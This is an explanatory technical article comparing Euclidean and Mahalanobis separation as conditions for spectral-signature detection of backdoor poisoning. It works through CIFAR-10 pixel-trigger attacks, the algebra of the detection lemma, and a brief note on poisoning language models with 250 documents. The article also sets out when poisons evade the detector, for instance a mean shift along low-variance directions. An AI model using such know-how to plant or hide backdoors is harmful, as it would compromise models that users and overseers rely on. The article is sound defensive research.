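# Mahalanobis versus Euclidean separation as the condition for detecting poisoned representations

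## Poisoned examples, learned representations and two measures of distance

A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker slips altered examples into a machine-learning model's training data. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built what the US standards institute NIST (2025) counts as the first backdoor attack. In one experiment they brightened a single pixel in the corner of images of handwritten digits, gave those images a wrong label and added them to the training set. They repeated this for all 90 combinations of true digit and wrong label. At least 99.9% of the images with the bright pixel received the attacker's label. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above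 that of an honestly trained network, so a user who tested the network on clean held-out images would not have noticed the attack.

An attacker may need very few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

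A defender who holds the training set can try to find the poisoned examples, delete them and train again. One family of defences searches for them among the vectors that the trained network computes internally. Success depends on how far the poisoned examples' vectors lie from the clean ones, but two reasonable measures of that distance can give opposite answers.

### The pixel attack on CIFAR-10

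CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses it to study backdoor attacks. In one example, the attacker takes photographs of aeroplanes, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each grey, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The attacker does nothing else, and the user trains the network on this data as usual.

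The training set contains thousands of aeroplanes labelled "airplane" and a few hundred labelled "bird". Only the grey pixel reliably distinguishes the second group from the first, so the network learns to treat it as a sign of a bird. After training, the network classifies an ordinary aeroplane correctly but classifies an aeroplane with the grey pixel as a bird. Here "bird" is the target label, and the mislabelled aeroplanes are the poisons.

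Tran and colleagues found that, for several pairs of classes, 250 poisons could be enough to make a network put close to 90% of the images bearing the trigger into the target class. The grey pixel on aeroplanes needed 500 poisons to reach that success rate. The poisoned networks kept an accuracy of 92–93% on ordinary test images, the same as a network trained on clean data. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports similar figures for trucks labelled as deer, with 92% on clean images and 89% on triggered ones using 250 poisons. With 125 poisons, the trigger worked 63% of the time.

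The poison fraction ε is the share of poisons among all training examples with the target label. Both groups of researchers instead divide by the 5,000 clean images, so they describe 250 poisons as 5% and 500 as 10%. The corresponding values of ε are 4.8% and 9.1%.

### Why a defender looks at representations, one label at a time

A person who looked at each image next to its label would notice a truck labeled "deer", but checking a large training set by hand takes a lot of work. Searching the raw images automatically also works poorly, because one altered pixel is a tiny change compared with the differences between any two photographs of birds. When Tran and colleagues ran their detection method directly on the images, the signal was too weak to find.

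The search works better on representations, the vectors of activations that a trained network computes for each example at a chosen layer. Training encourages the network to amplify the trigger on its way to that layer, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that poisoned examples should also look different in the activations. The network labels both a real bird and an aeroplane stamped with the trigger as "bird", but it uses bird features for the first and aeroplane features together with the trigger for the second. In their plots of the last hidden layer, for digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned classes split into two distinct clusters, and an unpoisoned class of reviews did not.

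The defender sorts the representations by label before analysing them. All the poisons carry the target label, so the data under that label consist of a large clean group and a small poisoned one. If the defender pooled all ten classes, 250 poisons would be 0.5% of the data instead of 4.8%, and the differences between birds, trucks and frogs would obscure whatever distinguishes the poisons. The defender does not usually know which label the attacker chose, and so has to analyse each label in turn.

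### Covariance and the top singular vector

Take the n training examples with one label and write h₁, …, hₙ for their representations, each a column of d numbers. Their mean is μ = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Subtracting μ from every representation centres the data. The covariance matrix is the average of the products of the centred vectors with themselves:

Σ = (1/n) [(h₁ − μ)(h₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (hₙ − μ)(hₙ − μ)ᵀ].

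The covariance matrix Σ is d × d. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Σ also determines the variance in every other direction. For a unit vector u, the projections u·(hᵢ − μ) have variance uᵀΣu.

An eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ is a vector v that Σ stretches without turning, so Σv = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. When v has length 1, λ is the variance of the data along v. Σ has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the one with the largest eigenvalue points in the direction of greatest variance. If M is the matrix whose rows are the centred representations, then MᵀM = nΣ, so the top eigenvector of Σ is also the top (right) singular vector of M. Software usually computes it by singular value decomposition of M.

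### The Spectral Signatures algorithm

Tran and colleagues turn this into a defence as follows.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poisons included.
2. Pick a label, run every training example with that label through the network and record the representations h₁, …, hₙ at a chosen layer.
3. Compute the mean μ and subtract it from each representation.
4. Find the top singular vector v of the centred representations.
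5. Give each example the spectral score τᵢ = (v·(hᵢ − μ))², its squared projection on v.
6. Delete the share 1.5ε of the examples with the highest scores, where ε is an upper limit that the defender assumes for the poison fraction.
7. Once steps 2 to 6 have covered every label, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Squaring the projection gives the same score whether the poisons lie in the direction of v or −v, which is necessary because both are equally valid solutions in step 4. The factor of 1.5 leaves a margin for error. With 250 poisons, the defender deletes 375 of the 5,250 examples carrying the target label, at least 125 of them clean, and about 375 clean images from each of the other nine classes. Losing these roughly 3,500 clean images out of 50,000 appears to do little harm. In one run with 250 cats labelled as horses, the algorithm removed every poison. Accuracy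 on ordinary test images was 92.60% before the removal and 92.57% after retraining. The share of cat images with the trigger that were classified as horses fell from 99.8% to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained without poisons.

The choice of layer matters somewhat. Tran and colleagues used a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and took the representations from its second-to-last block of layers, where the method removed the most poisons on average. Many of the later layers also worked. They also tried ranking examples by two cruder scores, the length of the representation and its projection on a random direction, but neither score separated the poisons from the clean images well enough.

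The algorithm finds the direction of greatest variance, whatever causes that variance, and gives poisons high scores only if they lie far out along it. None of its seven steps checks for a trigger or a wrong label. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the clean and poisoned representations to differ by much more than the clean ones differ among themselves. Consistent with this, NIST reports that outlier detection on representations has been effective for image classifiers, but that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it and less well against stealthy attacks. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that researchers still commonly test new attacks against this algorithm and the clustering method of Chen and colleagues.

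### Two measures of distance

The Euclidean distance of a point x from the mean μ is the ordinary straight-line length ‖x − μ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. It treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936 in connection with the comparison of skulls, takes account of how widely the data spread in each direction:

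d_M(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Along an eigenvector of Σ this amounts to dividing the distance by the standard deviation of the data in that direction.

Suppose that clean data in two dimensions have mean (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and no correlation between the two. Point A lies at (12, 0) and point B at (0, 5). A is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance, at 12 against 5. B is farther in Mahalanobis distance, since A is 12/10 = 1.2 standard deviations from the mean and B is 5/1 = 5. The Mahalanobis ranking is more informative for spotting a foreign point. If the data follow a normal distribution, about 23% of clean points lie at least as far out as A in the first coordinate, while fewer than one in a million lie as far out as B in the second.

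Whitening turns one distance into the other. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, define it as a linear transformation z = Wx after which the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and they show that any matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ will do. The link with Mahalanobis distance takes one line. After whitening, the squared Euclidean distance between x and μ is

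‖Wx − Wμ‖² = (x − μ)ᵀ WᵀW (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance before whitening. In the example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. A moves to (1.2, 0), B stays at (0, 5), and an ordinary ruler now gives the Mahalanobis distances.

Infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition on W, but they differ only by a rotation, which doesn't change lengths. A common choice is W = Σ^(−1/2), which rotates the data so that the eigenvectors of Σ line up with the axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back. Every choice requires the data to vary in every direction, since otherwise Σ has no inverse.

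A defender who wants to whiten must also choose a covariance matrix. The useful one is the clean covariance, Σ_c, computed from the clean representations with the target label. But the defender cannot tell which representations are clean, and can directly compute only the contaminated covariance of clean and poisoned representations together. The two can be very different because, as *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (2019) points out, a single corrupted point can distort the ordinary covariance matrix without limit. Adding one point at (0, 1000) to 999 clean points from the example raises the variance of the second coordinate from 1 to about 1,000.

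A robust covariance estimate is an estimate of Σ_c that stays accurate even when an adversary has chosen a fraction of the data points it is computed from. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an efficient algorithm for computing one when the clean data are normally distributed. With enough examples, the algorithm's error is roughly proportional to the fraction chosen by the adversary and does not grow with the number of dimensions.

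Both distances apply to the gap between the two groups as well as to single points. The mean shift, Δ, is the mean of the poisoned representations minus the mean of the clean ones with the same label. Its ordinary length, ‖Δ‖, is the Euclidean separation of the groups. Its length after whitening with the clean covariance, ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)Δ‖, is their Mahalanobis separation. Tran and colleagues support their algorithm with a lemma about the Euclidean separation. Hayase and colleagues whiten with a robust covariance estimate before scoring, so the Mahalanobis separation is the relevant one for their method.

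## Planes labelled as birds: when Euclidean separation is enough

A small group of points whose mean differs from that of the rest adds variance along the line between the two means. The lemma Tran and colleagues give to support their algorithm relies on this fact. If the added variance is large enough, the top singular vector turns towards the poisons and the spectral score can identify them. The amount needed depends on how widely the clean representations already vary. The published figures are detailed enough to check this for two of the attacks, on birds and on cats.

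### The covariance of a mixture

Let the clean representations with the target label have mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and let the poisoned ones have mean μ_p = μ_c + Δ and covariance Σ_p. A fraction ε of the examples are poisoned, so the mean of all the representations is μ = μ_c + εΔ. Subtracting μ from a clean representation h gives (h − μ_c) − εΔ, and subtracting it from a poisoned one gives (h − μ_p) + (1−ε)Δ.

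To get the covariance, multiply each of these differences by its own transpose and average. Within each group the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a group's own mean average to zero. The clean group contributes Σ_c + ε²ΔΔᵀ and the poisoned group Σ_p + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the groups by 1−ε and ε gives ΔΔᵀ the coefficient (1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)², which simplifies to ε(1−ε). The contaminated covariance is therefore

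Σ = (1−ε)Σ_c + εΣ_p + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Along a unit vector u, the last term contributes ε(1−ε)(u·Δ)². This is zero when u is perpendicular to Δ and reaches its maximum, the added variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², when u is parallel to Δ. With 500 poisons and 5,000 clean examples, ε is 1/11 and the added variance is about 8% of ‖Δ‖². Doubling the distance between the groups quadruples the added variance, while doubling the number of poisons less than doubles it.

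Statisticians use the same identity to protect estimates of a mean against outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, start from how far the outliers move the mean. If a share ε of the points moves it by δ in some direction, those points must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction, so they contribute at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. An adversary who moves the mean appreciably with few points must therefore inflate the variance, and the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives the direction in which the inflation is greatest.

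### Alignment and gap

The spectral score can find the poisons only if the top singular vector points at least roughly along Δ (alignment) and the two groups lie far apart along that vector compared with the spread within each group (gap).

Alignment has an exact condition in a simple case. Suppose that the two groups have the same covariance and that Δ lies along an eigenvector u of Σ_c, where the clean variance is λ_u. Adding ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ then leaves every eigenvector as it was and changes only one eigenvalue, which rises from λ_u to λ_u + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². If λ_1 is the largest clean variance in any direction, the top singular vector lies along Δ exactly when

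λ_u + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > λ_1.

When the left side is smaller, the top singular vector is orthogonal to Δ, so the two groups' projections onto it have the same mean. This can happen even when the mean shift is large, if the shift lies along a direction in which the clean data vary little.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a gap between the groups. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the clean data have standard deviations of 10 and 1. With ε = 1/11, a mean shift of 5 along the first coordinate raises the variance there from 100 to about 102. The top singular vector lies exactly along Δ, but the groups are only half a standard deviation apart and overlap heavily. A shift of 40 along the second coordinate raises the variance there from 1 to about 133, which exceeds the first coordinate's variance of 100. The top singular vector again lies along Δ, but the groups are now 40 standard deviations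 apart.

When both requirements hold, the position of the joint mean helps the defender. The clean mean lies ε‖Δ‖ from the joint mean, and the poisoned mean lies (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from it on the other side. With ε = 1/11, the poisoned mean is ten times as far away, so the poisons get the high scores even though squaring the projections discards their sign.

### The lemma and its proof

Tran and colleagues define success by a threshold. Let v be the top eigenvector of the contaminated covariance. They call the clean and poisoned distributions ε-spectrally separable if there is some t > 0 for which

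Pr[|v·(h − μ)| > t] < ε for clean h, and Pr[|v·(h − μ)| < t] < ε for poisoned h.

The definition requires that less than a share ε of the clean representations lie beyond the threshold and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall short of it. This does not guarantee that deleting the ε-fraction of points farthest out along v removes all the poisons, although Tran and colleagues say it essentially does. With 5,000 clean examples and 500 poisons, up to 454 clean examples may lie beyond the threshold, and they could all score higher than every poison. Deleting the top 500 points would then remove only 46 poisons, and deleting the top 750, as the algorithm does, would remove 296. Real data may separate better than this.

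Their Lemma 3.1 gives a condition for separability. Suppose that neither group has variance greater than σ² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the two distributions are ε-spectrally separable. The direction of Δ does not enter into the condition.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to establish a gap. If a distribution's variance along some direction is at most σ², the inequality limits the share lying more than s from the mean in that direction to σ²/s². Choosing s = σ/√ε makes this limit ε.

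Lemma 3.2 turns the inequality into a threshold. Let g = |v·Δ| be the distance between the two means along v. The clean mean lies εg from the joint mean, so setting t = εg + σ/√ε leaves at most a share ε of the clean representations beyond the threshold. The poisoned mean lies (1−ε)g from the joint mean. A poison can fall short of t only by straying from its own mean by more than

(1−ε)g − t = (1−2ε)g − σ/√ε.

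If this distance is also at least σ/√ε, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of such poisons to ε. For small ε, this condition becomes g² ≥ 4σ²/ε.

Lemma 3.3 shows that v is well enough aligned with Δ to provide such a g. Because v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along it is at least as large as the variance along Δ, and so at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². By the mixture identity, the variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1−ε)g². Putting the two bounds together gives

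g² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

When ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε and ε < 1/2, the subtracted term is at most a third of ‖Δ‖². It follows that g² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², and hence at least 4σ²/ε. (Tran and colleagues state the lemma with 2σ²/ε, which would be too little for the threshold argument, but their proof gives the larger figure.)

The published proof has one slip in the threshold argument, where it replaces the factor 1−2ε with 1. With the factor restored, the argument supports the constant 6 only for ε up to about 0.05, which covers 250 poisons among 5,250 examples. For 500 poisons, the constant must be about 7.1. The correction does not change the form of the condition, and Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimise them.

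The factor 1/ε enters the lemma in two ways. For alignment, the added variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² must be comparable to σ², which requires ‖Δ‖² to be of the order of σ²/ε. For the gap, Chebyshev's inequality uses only a distribution's variance, so it has to allow for very heavy tails. With ε = 1/11, it places the threshold 3.3 standard deviations from the clean mean, whereas a normal distribution has 1/11 of its mass more than 1.7 standard deviations from its mean. Data with light tails would therefore reduce the 1/ε in the gap requirement to a logarithm, but would not change the variance that a given mean shift adds.

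The bound σ² has to cover the direction of greatest variance, because the proof needs a limit on the clean variance along v before the direction of v is known. The direction in which the clean data varies most is the one that could displace Δ as the top singular vector. Even if v lies mostly along Δ, it may lean partly towards that direction, and the clean variance along v blurs the scores. Only a defender who already knew Δ could project onto it directly and ignore the variance elsewhere. The University of Washington's more recent *Lecture 4* (2025) keeps the assumption, proving a version of the result for data sets in which the clean points have variance at most C in every direction.

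Tran and colleagues state Lemma 3.1 for distributions and add a corollary for random samples, which raises the constant to 10 and requires on the order of (d log n)/ε examples. A defender who only wants to clean a given training set doesn't need the corollary, because the lemma holds for any distributions with finite covariance, including the uniform distributions over the clean training examples and over the poisons. The means and variances are then those of the actual representations.

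### Checking the lemma on birds and cats

Tran and colleagues report statistics for two attacks, one using planes marked with a grey pixel and labelled as birds, the other using cars marked with a brown pixel and labelled as cats. For each target class, they give the largest singular values of the centred representations with and without the poisons, and how far the poisons move the mean. They do not compare these figures with their lemma, but we can calculate everything needed for the comparison from them.

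The calculation depends on the number of poisons, which the table of statistics omits. The caption of the score plot gives 5,000 clean examples and 500 poisons, the number that both backdoors needed to work about 90% of the time. The statistics are also inconsistent with 250 poisons, because a shift of 6.194 in the mean of the bird class would then imply an added variance of 767, but the largest variance of the contaminated class in any direction would be only 496.

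With 500 poisons, the joint mean lies ε‖Δ‖ = ‖Δ‖/11 from the clean mean, so ‖Δ‖ is 11 × 6.194, or about 68. The largest variance of the clean birds is the square of their largest singular value divided by the number of examples, 1194.2²/5000, or about 285.

| | Planes labelled as birds | Cars labelled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the mean, ε‖Δ‖ | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Euclidean separation, ‖Δ‖ | 68.1 | 80.8 |
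| Added variance, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² | 384 | 539 |
| Largest clean variance, λ_1 | 285 | 207 |
| Largest variance with the poisons | 473 | 645 |
| ‖Δ‖² | 4,640 | 6,520 |
| ‖Δ‖² required by Lemma 3.1, 6λ_1/ε | 18,800 | 13,650 |

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) correctly describes the conditions for spectral signatures as sufficient and says they hold in several natural scenarios, but the inequality in Lemma 3.1 fails in both of the attacks for which Tran and colleagues give the figures. The squared separation is about a quarter of the required value for the birds and about half for the cats. The shortfall may be larger, since σ² must also bound the poisons' own variance, which Tran and colleagues do not report.

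The top singular vector still finds the poisons. In both classes the added variance is larger than the largest clean variance, so the exact condition for alignment in the simple case would hold for any value of λ_u. The singular values also show that poisoning added a new top direction. For the birds, the two largest were 1,194 and 1,116 before poisoning. Afterwards the largest was 1,613, and the second and third were 1,207 and 1,130, close to the old first and second. For the cats, the two largest were 1,017 and 892 before poisoning, and the three largest afterwards were 1,884, 1,031 and 914.

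The mixture identity bounds the angle between v and Δ if we assume that the poisons vary no more along v than the clean birds do in their widest direction. Spread within the groups then contributes at most 285 of the variance of 473 along v, so the mean shift contributes at least 188. It would contribute 384 if v lay along Δ, so the squared cosine of the angle is at least 188/384, or 0.49, and the angle is at most 46 degrees. The same calculation for the cats gives at most 26 degrees.

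In these attacks, the two means are far apart by either measure. No direction in the contaminated bird class has a variance above 473, and the mean shift accounts for 384 of the variance along Δ. This leaves at most 90 for the spread within the groups, so the clean variance along Δ is at most about 99, roughly a third of the variance in the widest direction. The two means are therefore at least 6.9 clean standard deviations apart along Δ for the birds, and 7.5 for the cats. The Mahalanobis separation ρ is never smaller than the separation measured this way, so it is also at least 6.9 for the birds and 7.5 for the cats.

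All of this assumes the published numbers are singular values of the matrix of centred representations, as the paper's text describes them. The caption instead attributes them to the covariance matrix. If the caption is right, the rise from 1,017 to 1,884 would require the poisoned cars to have more than four times the variance that the clean cats have in their widest direction, which seems unlikely.

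A defender could not have made these comparisons, because they require the clean variance. A largest variance of 473 looks suspicious only to someone who knows that clean birds give 285. Algorithms for robust mean estimation avoid this problem by assuming a known bound on the clean variance. The filter in the University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) scores points by the same squared projections, but only while the top eigenvalue exceeds a constant based on that bound. It reduces the weight of each point in proportion to its score, recomputes the top eigenvector and repeats. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues deletes a fixed share of the points in a single pass, whatever the top eigenvalue is.

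Comparing raw scores between classes doesn't solve the problem either. The average spectral score in a class equals its variance in the direction where it varies most, so a class that naturally varies more has higher scores. To correct for this, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* replaces each score with its percentile rank within the class and flags the top 10%. This makes scores comparable between classes, but it also flags a tenth of every clean class.

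### Fewer poisons

Halving the number of poisons from 500 to 250 lowers ε from 1/11 to 1/21 and ε(1−ε) from 0.083 to 0.045. If Δ stayed the same, the added variance would fall from 384 to 211 for the birds and from 539 to 296 for the cats. The cats' added variance would still exceed their largest clean variance of 207, but the birds' would be below 285. In the simple case, alignment for the birds would then require a clean variance of at least 75 along Δ, which is close to the maximum possible value of about 99.

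The calculation is only a guide, because a network trained on fewer poisons may respond less to the trigger and produce a shorter Δ, but the removal results agree with it. The first two attacks in the main results appear to use the same planes and cars. The table below shows how often images with the trigger received the target label before and after the defence, and the last column gives the rate for a network trained on clean data.

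| Attack | Poisons | Trigger success before | Poisons left | Trigger success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Planes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With 250 poisons the algorithm missed 23% of the planes and 10% of the cars, compared with 1% and none with 500. It still found 193 of the 250 planes, whereas deleting 375 examples at random would have caught about 18, so the top singular vector must still have been fairly well aligned with Δ. The backdoor disappeared in all four cases, even the one with 57 poisons left. A defence can miss some poisons if too few remain to plant the backdoor again. When Hayase and colleagues labelled trucks as deer, the trigger worked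 33% of the time with 62 poisons and only 7.5% with 31.

For the other six attacks in the main results, at most 10 of 250 poisons remained, and at most 3 of 500. After retraining, accuracy on ordinary test images was between 92.2% and 93.0% across all eight attacks, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data.

The supplement lists 18 triggers, each tried with 250 and with 500 poisons. With 250 poisons, 12 of the triggers worked at least 95% of the time, and at most one poison remained after removal in each of those runs. The other six worked less than 90% of the time and left 57, 24, 14, 10, 7 and 1 poisons. With 500 poisons, no run left more than 7. A network that has learned the trigger well probably also moves the poisons' representations farther from the clean ones, which makes a successful attack easier to detect. This is an inference, because Tran and colleagues do not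 report Δ for these runs. The results for VGG, an older type of image classifier, show the same pattern. With 500 poisons per run, the three triggers that worked less than 90% of the time left 23, 12 and 9, and the rest left at most 2.

### Other sources of variance

The mixture identity applies to any two groups within a class, including two clean ones. If a class consists of two equal halves whose means are a distance a apart, the split adds a²/4 to the variance along the line between the means. With 500 poisons among 5,500 examples, the halves add as much variance as the poisons do when their means are only 58% as far apart as the poison and clean means. With 250 poisons, 43% is enough. A balanced split is therefore much more likely to determine the top singular vector than a small group at the same distance.

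A conference reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper raised this objection, giving the example of a mammal class containing bears, dogs and cats. The published paper includes a test in which cats and dogs share the label "pets" and the attacker adds cars with that label. The algorithm removed every poison in all eight runs, but the reviewer still thought that Tran and colleagues had not tested strongly multimodal classes. The objection has force, because a network trained to give cats and dogs the same label may have brought their representations close together. The experiment shows that merging two labels need not hide the poisons, but Tran and colleagues do not report how far apart the cat and dog representations were.

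Differences in how the two groups were processed can also shift the mean. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies an attack on spiking neural networks, which process timed pulses, in which the attacker alters only the timing. In the original test, only the clean examples were randomly augmented, so the spectral score might have picked up the augmentation. In two of six settings, the score separated the poisons perfectly, even when both groups were augmented. Augmentation alone produced no separation. In the other four settings, the score did not reproduce any separation between poisons and clean examples.

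Hayase and colleagues reran the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network and the same rule for how many examples to delete, but had less success than Tran and colleagues. With a single-pixel trigger on trucks labelled as deer, the algorithm removed 471 of 500 poisons (94%), 103 of 250 (41%) and none of 125. For nine other pairs of classes with 500 poisons, it removed between 195 and 491. Where it removed only 195, from cars labelled as horses, the trigger still worked 93% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues do not report the mean shifts, so the added variance in these runs is unknown. But the steep fall in the share of poisons removed from the deer class is what we would expect if the added variance became too small to determine the top singular vector.

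## A shift along a low-variance direction: how the top singular vector misses it

The alignment condition implies that the top singular vector can miss a large mean shift along a direction in which the clean representations vary little. A two-dimensional example shows how large the distances can be.

### Ten standard deviations away and still missed

Suppose the clean representations are normally distributed with mean (0, 0), variance 100 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and no correlation. A share ε = 0.05 of the examples are poisons, which are normally distributed with the same covariance but have their mean shifted by Δ = (0, 10). The clean standard deviation along the second axis is 1, so the two means are ten clean standard deviations apart and ρ = 10. A defender who looked only at the second coordinate and drew a line halfway between the means would misclassify about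 3 in 10 million examples.

The Spectral Signatures algorithm uses the first coordinate instead. By the mixture identity, the shift adds ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² = 0.0475 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance along the second axis, raising it from 1 to 5.75. The variance along the first axis is still 100, so the top singular vector is the first axis. The spectral score is therefore the square of the first coordinate, which has the same distribution in both groups. If 50 of 1,000 examples are poisons, the algorithm deletes the 75 examples with the highest scores. On average, fewer than four of those are poisons, and the poison fraction stays at 5%.

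The top singular vector switches to the second axis only when 1 + 0.0475‖Δ‖² exceeds 100, which requires a shift longer than about 46. With σ² = 100, the lemma of Tran and colleagues requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6 × 100/0.05 = 12,000, or a length of about 110. Adding more poisons at the same distance would not help the defender, because ε(1−ε) is at most 1/4, so a shift of length 10 can add at most 25 to the variance, even if half the examples are poisons.

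The same calculation works for any shift along an eigenvector of the clean covariance. If the clean variance along the shift is λ_u and the largest clean variance is λ_1, then ρ² = ‖Δ‖²/λ_u, and dividing the alignment condition by λ_u gives

ρ² > (λ_1/λ_u − 1) / (ε(1−ε)).

The Mahalanobis separation that the algorithm needs therefore grows with the ratio of the two variances. At ε = 0.05, a ratio of 100 requires a separation of 46 standard deviations, and a ratio of 10,000 requires about 459. Hayase and colleagues likewise attribute the algorithm's failures to a clean covariance with a large condition number (the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest), where the variance along the poisons' direction is much smaller than the variance along the top direction.

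### A narrow direction or a wide one

The shift lies in a low-variance direction, where the poisons are well separated from the clean data. The top singular vector misses the shift because it points toward the high-variance clean directions instead, but it can be misleading to say that the poisons hide among those directions. A shift that does lie in a high-variance direction, and is small compared with the clean variance there, is hard to find for a different reason, which is that the poisoned and clean representations overlap.

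The table varies the mean shift and keeps everything else in the example the same. The last column gives the expected share of the poisons among the 7.5% of examples that the algorithm deletes.

| Mean shift Δ | Euclidean separation | Mahalanobis separation | Top singular vector | Standard deviations between the means along it | Poisons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | first axis | 0 | 7.5% |
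| (7.1, 7.1) | 10 | 7.1 | 1.4° from first axis | 0.7 | 14% |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | first axis | 1 | 19% |
| (0, 40) | 40 | 40 | first axis | 0 | 7.5% |
| (0, 50) | 50 | 50 | second axis | 50 | 100% |

Among the three shifts of length 10, the algorithm does best on the one with the smallest Mahalanobis separation, but it still leaves four fifths of those poisons in place. The algorithm can also fail when the shift isn't exactly perpendicular to the widest direction. In the second row, a shift at 45 degrees to both axes tilts the top singular vector by little more than one degree, so the poisons' large displacement along the second axis hardly affects their scores.

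Whitening with the clean covariance would expose the shift of (0, 10). The clean variance becomes 1 in both directions, and the shift raises the variance along the second axis to 5.75. Whitening turns the shift of (10, 0) into (1, 0), which raises the variance along the first axis to only 1.0475. With enough data, the top singular vector would point along this shift, as it did before whitening, but the clean and poisoned means would still be one standard deviation apart.

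No choice of direction or scale would do much better. Jolliffe (2002) notes in *Principal Component Analysis* that when two normal populations differ only in their means, the error rate of the best linear rule depends on the Mahalanobis distance between them. At ρ = 1, a line halfway between the means puts 31% of each group on the wrong side. Even a defender who knew the direction and sign of the shift, and deleted the 7.5% of examples farthest along it, would remove only about 30% of the poisons.

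### When the defence raises the poison fraction

In the example so far, the algorithm's deletions leave the poison fraction unchanged. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Shuaiqi Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the deletions increase it. The paper is about federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without handing over their data, but the example also applies to a single training set.

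The clean representations have mean zero and covariance

Σ_c = σ²(I − (1−δ)uuᵀ),

where u is a unit vector, I is the identity matrix and δ is a number between 0 and 1. The clean variance is σ² in every direction perpendicular to u and only δσ² along u. All the poisons sit at the single point au, so their own covariance is zero. The mean shift has length a, and the contaminated covariance has variance (1−ε)σ² perpendicular to u and (1−ε)δσ² + ε(1−ε)a² along u. Comparing the two shows that the top singular vector is perpendicular to u whenever

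σ²(1−δ) > εa².

Under this condition every poison has a spectral score of zero, because the joint mean also lies on the line through u. The algorithm therefore deletes only clean examples, so the poison fraction rises from ε to ε/(1 − 1.5ε). Setting σ² = 100, δ = 0.01 and a = 10 reproduces the variances and shift of the two-dimensional example, except that all 50 poisons are now at (0, 10). Deleting 75 of the 950 clean examples raises the poison fraction from 5% to 5.4%.

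Shuaiqi Wang and colleagues use the construction to show that a defence can fail without whitening on data where their own defence, which whitens robustly, has a guarantee. The poisons must therefore satisfy the separation condition of their theorem. For poisons with zero covariance this is ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε)), where c is a constant that depends on how far the defender wants to reduce the poison fraction. They state that the condition holds when δ ≤ a/(c² log(1/ε)), but this appears to omit a square and a factor of σ². The clean standard deviation along u is σ√δ, so ρ = a/(σ√δ), and the condition holds when

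δ ≤ a²/(σ²c² log(1/ε)).

The units support the correction, because δ is a ratio of two variances and has no units, while a is a length, so a bound proportional to a alone would change if the representations were rescaled. The slip matters for the next step, which increases σ² to push the top singular vector away from u. If δ stayed fixed, as the stated bound permits, increasing σ² would also widen the clean data along u, and ρ would eventually fall below the required value. The argument works if δ shrinks as σ² grows, so that the clean variance δσ² along u stays fixed at or below a²/(c² log(1/ε)). The separation ρ then stays large enough, while the variance in every other direction can grow as large as desired.

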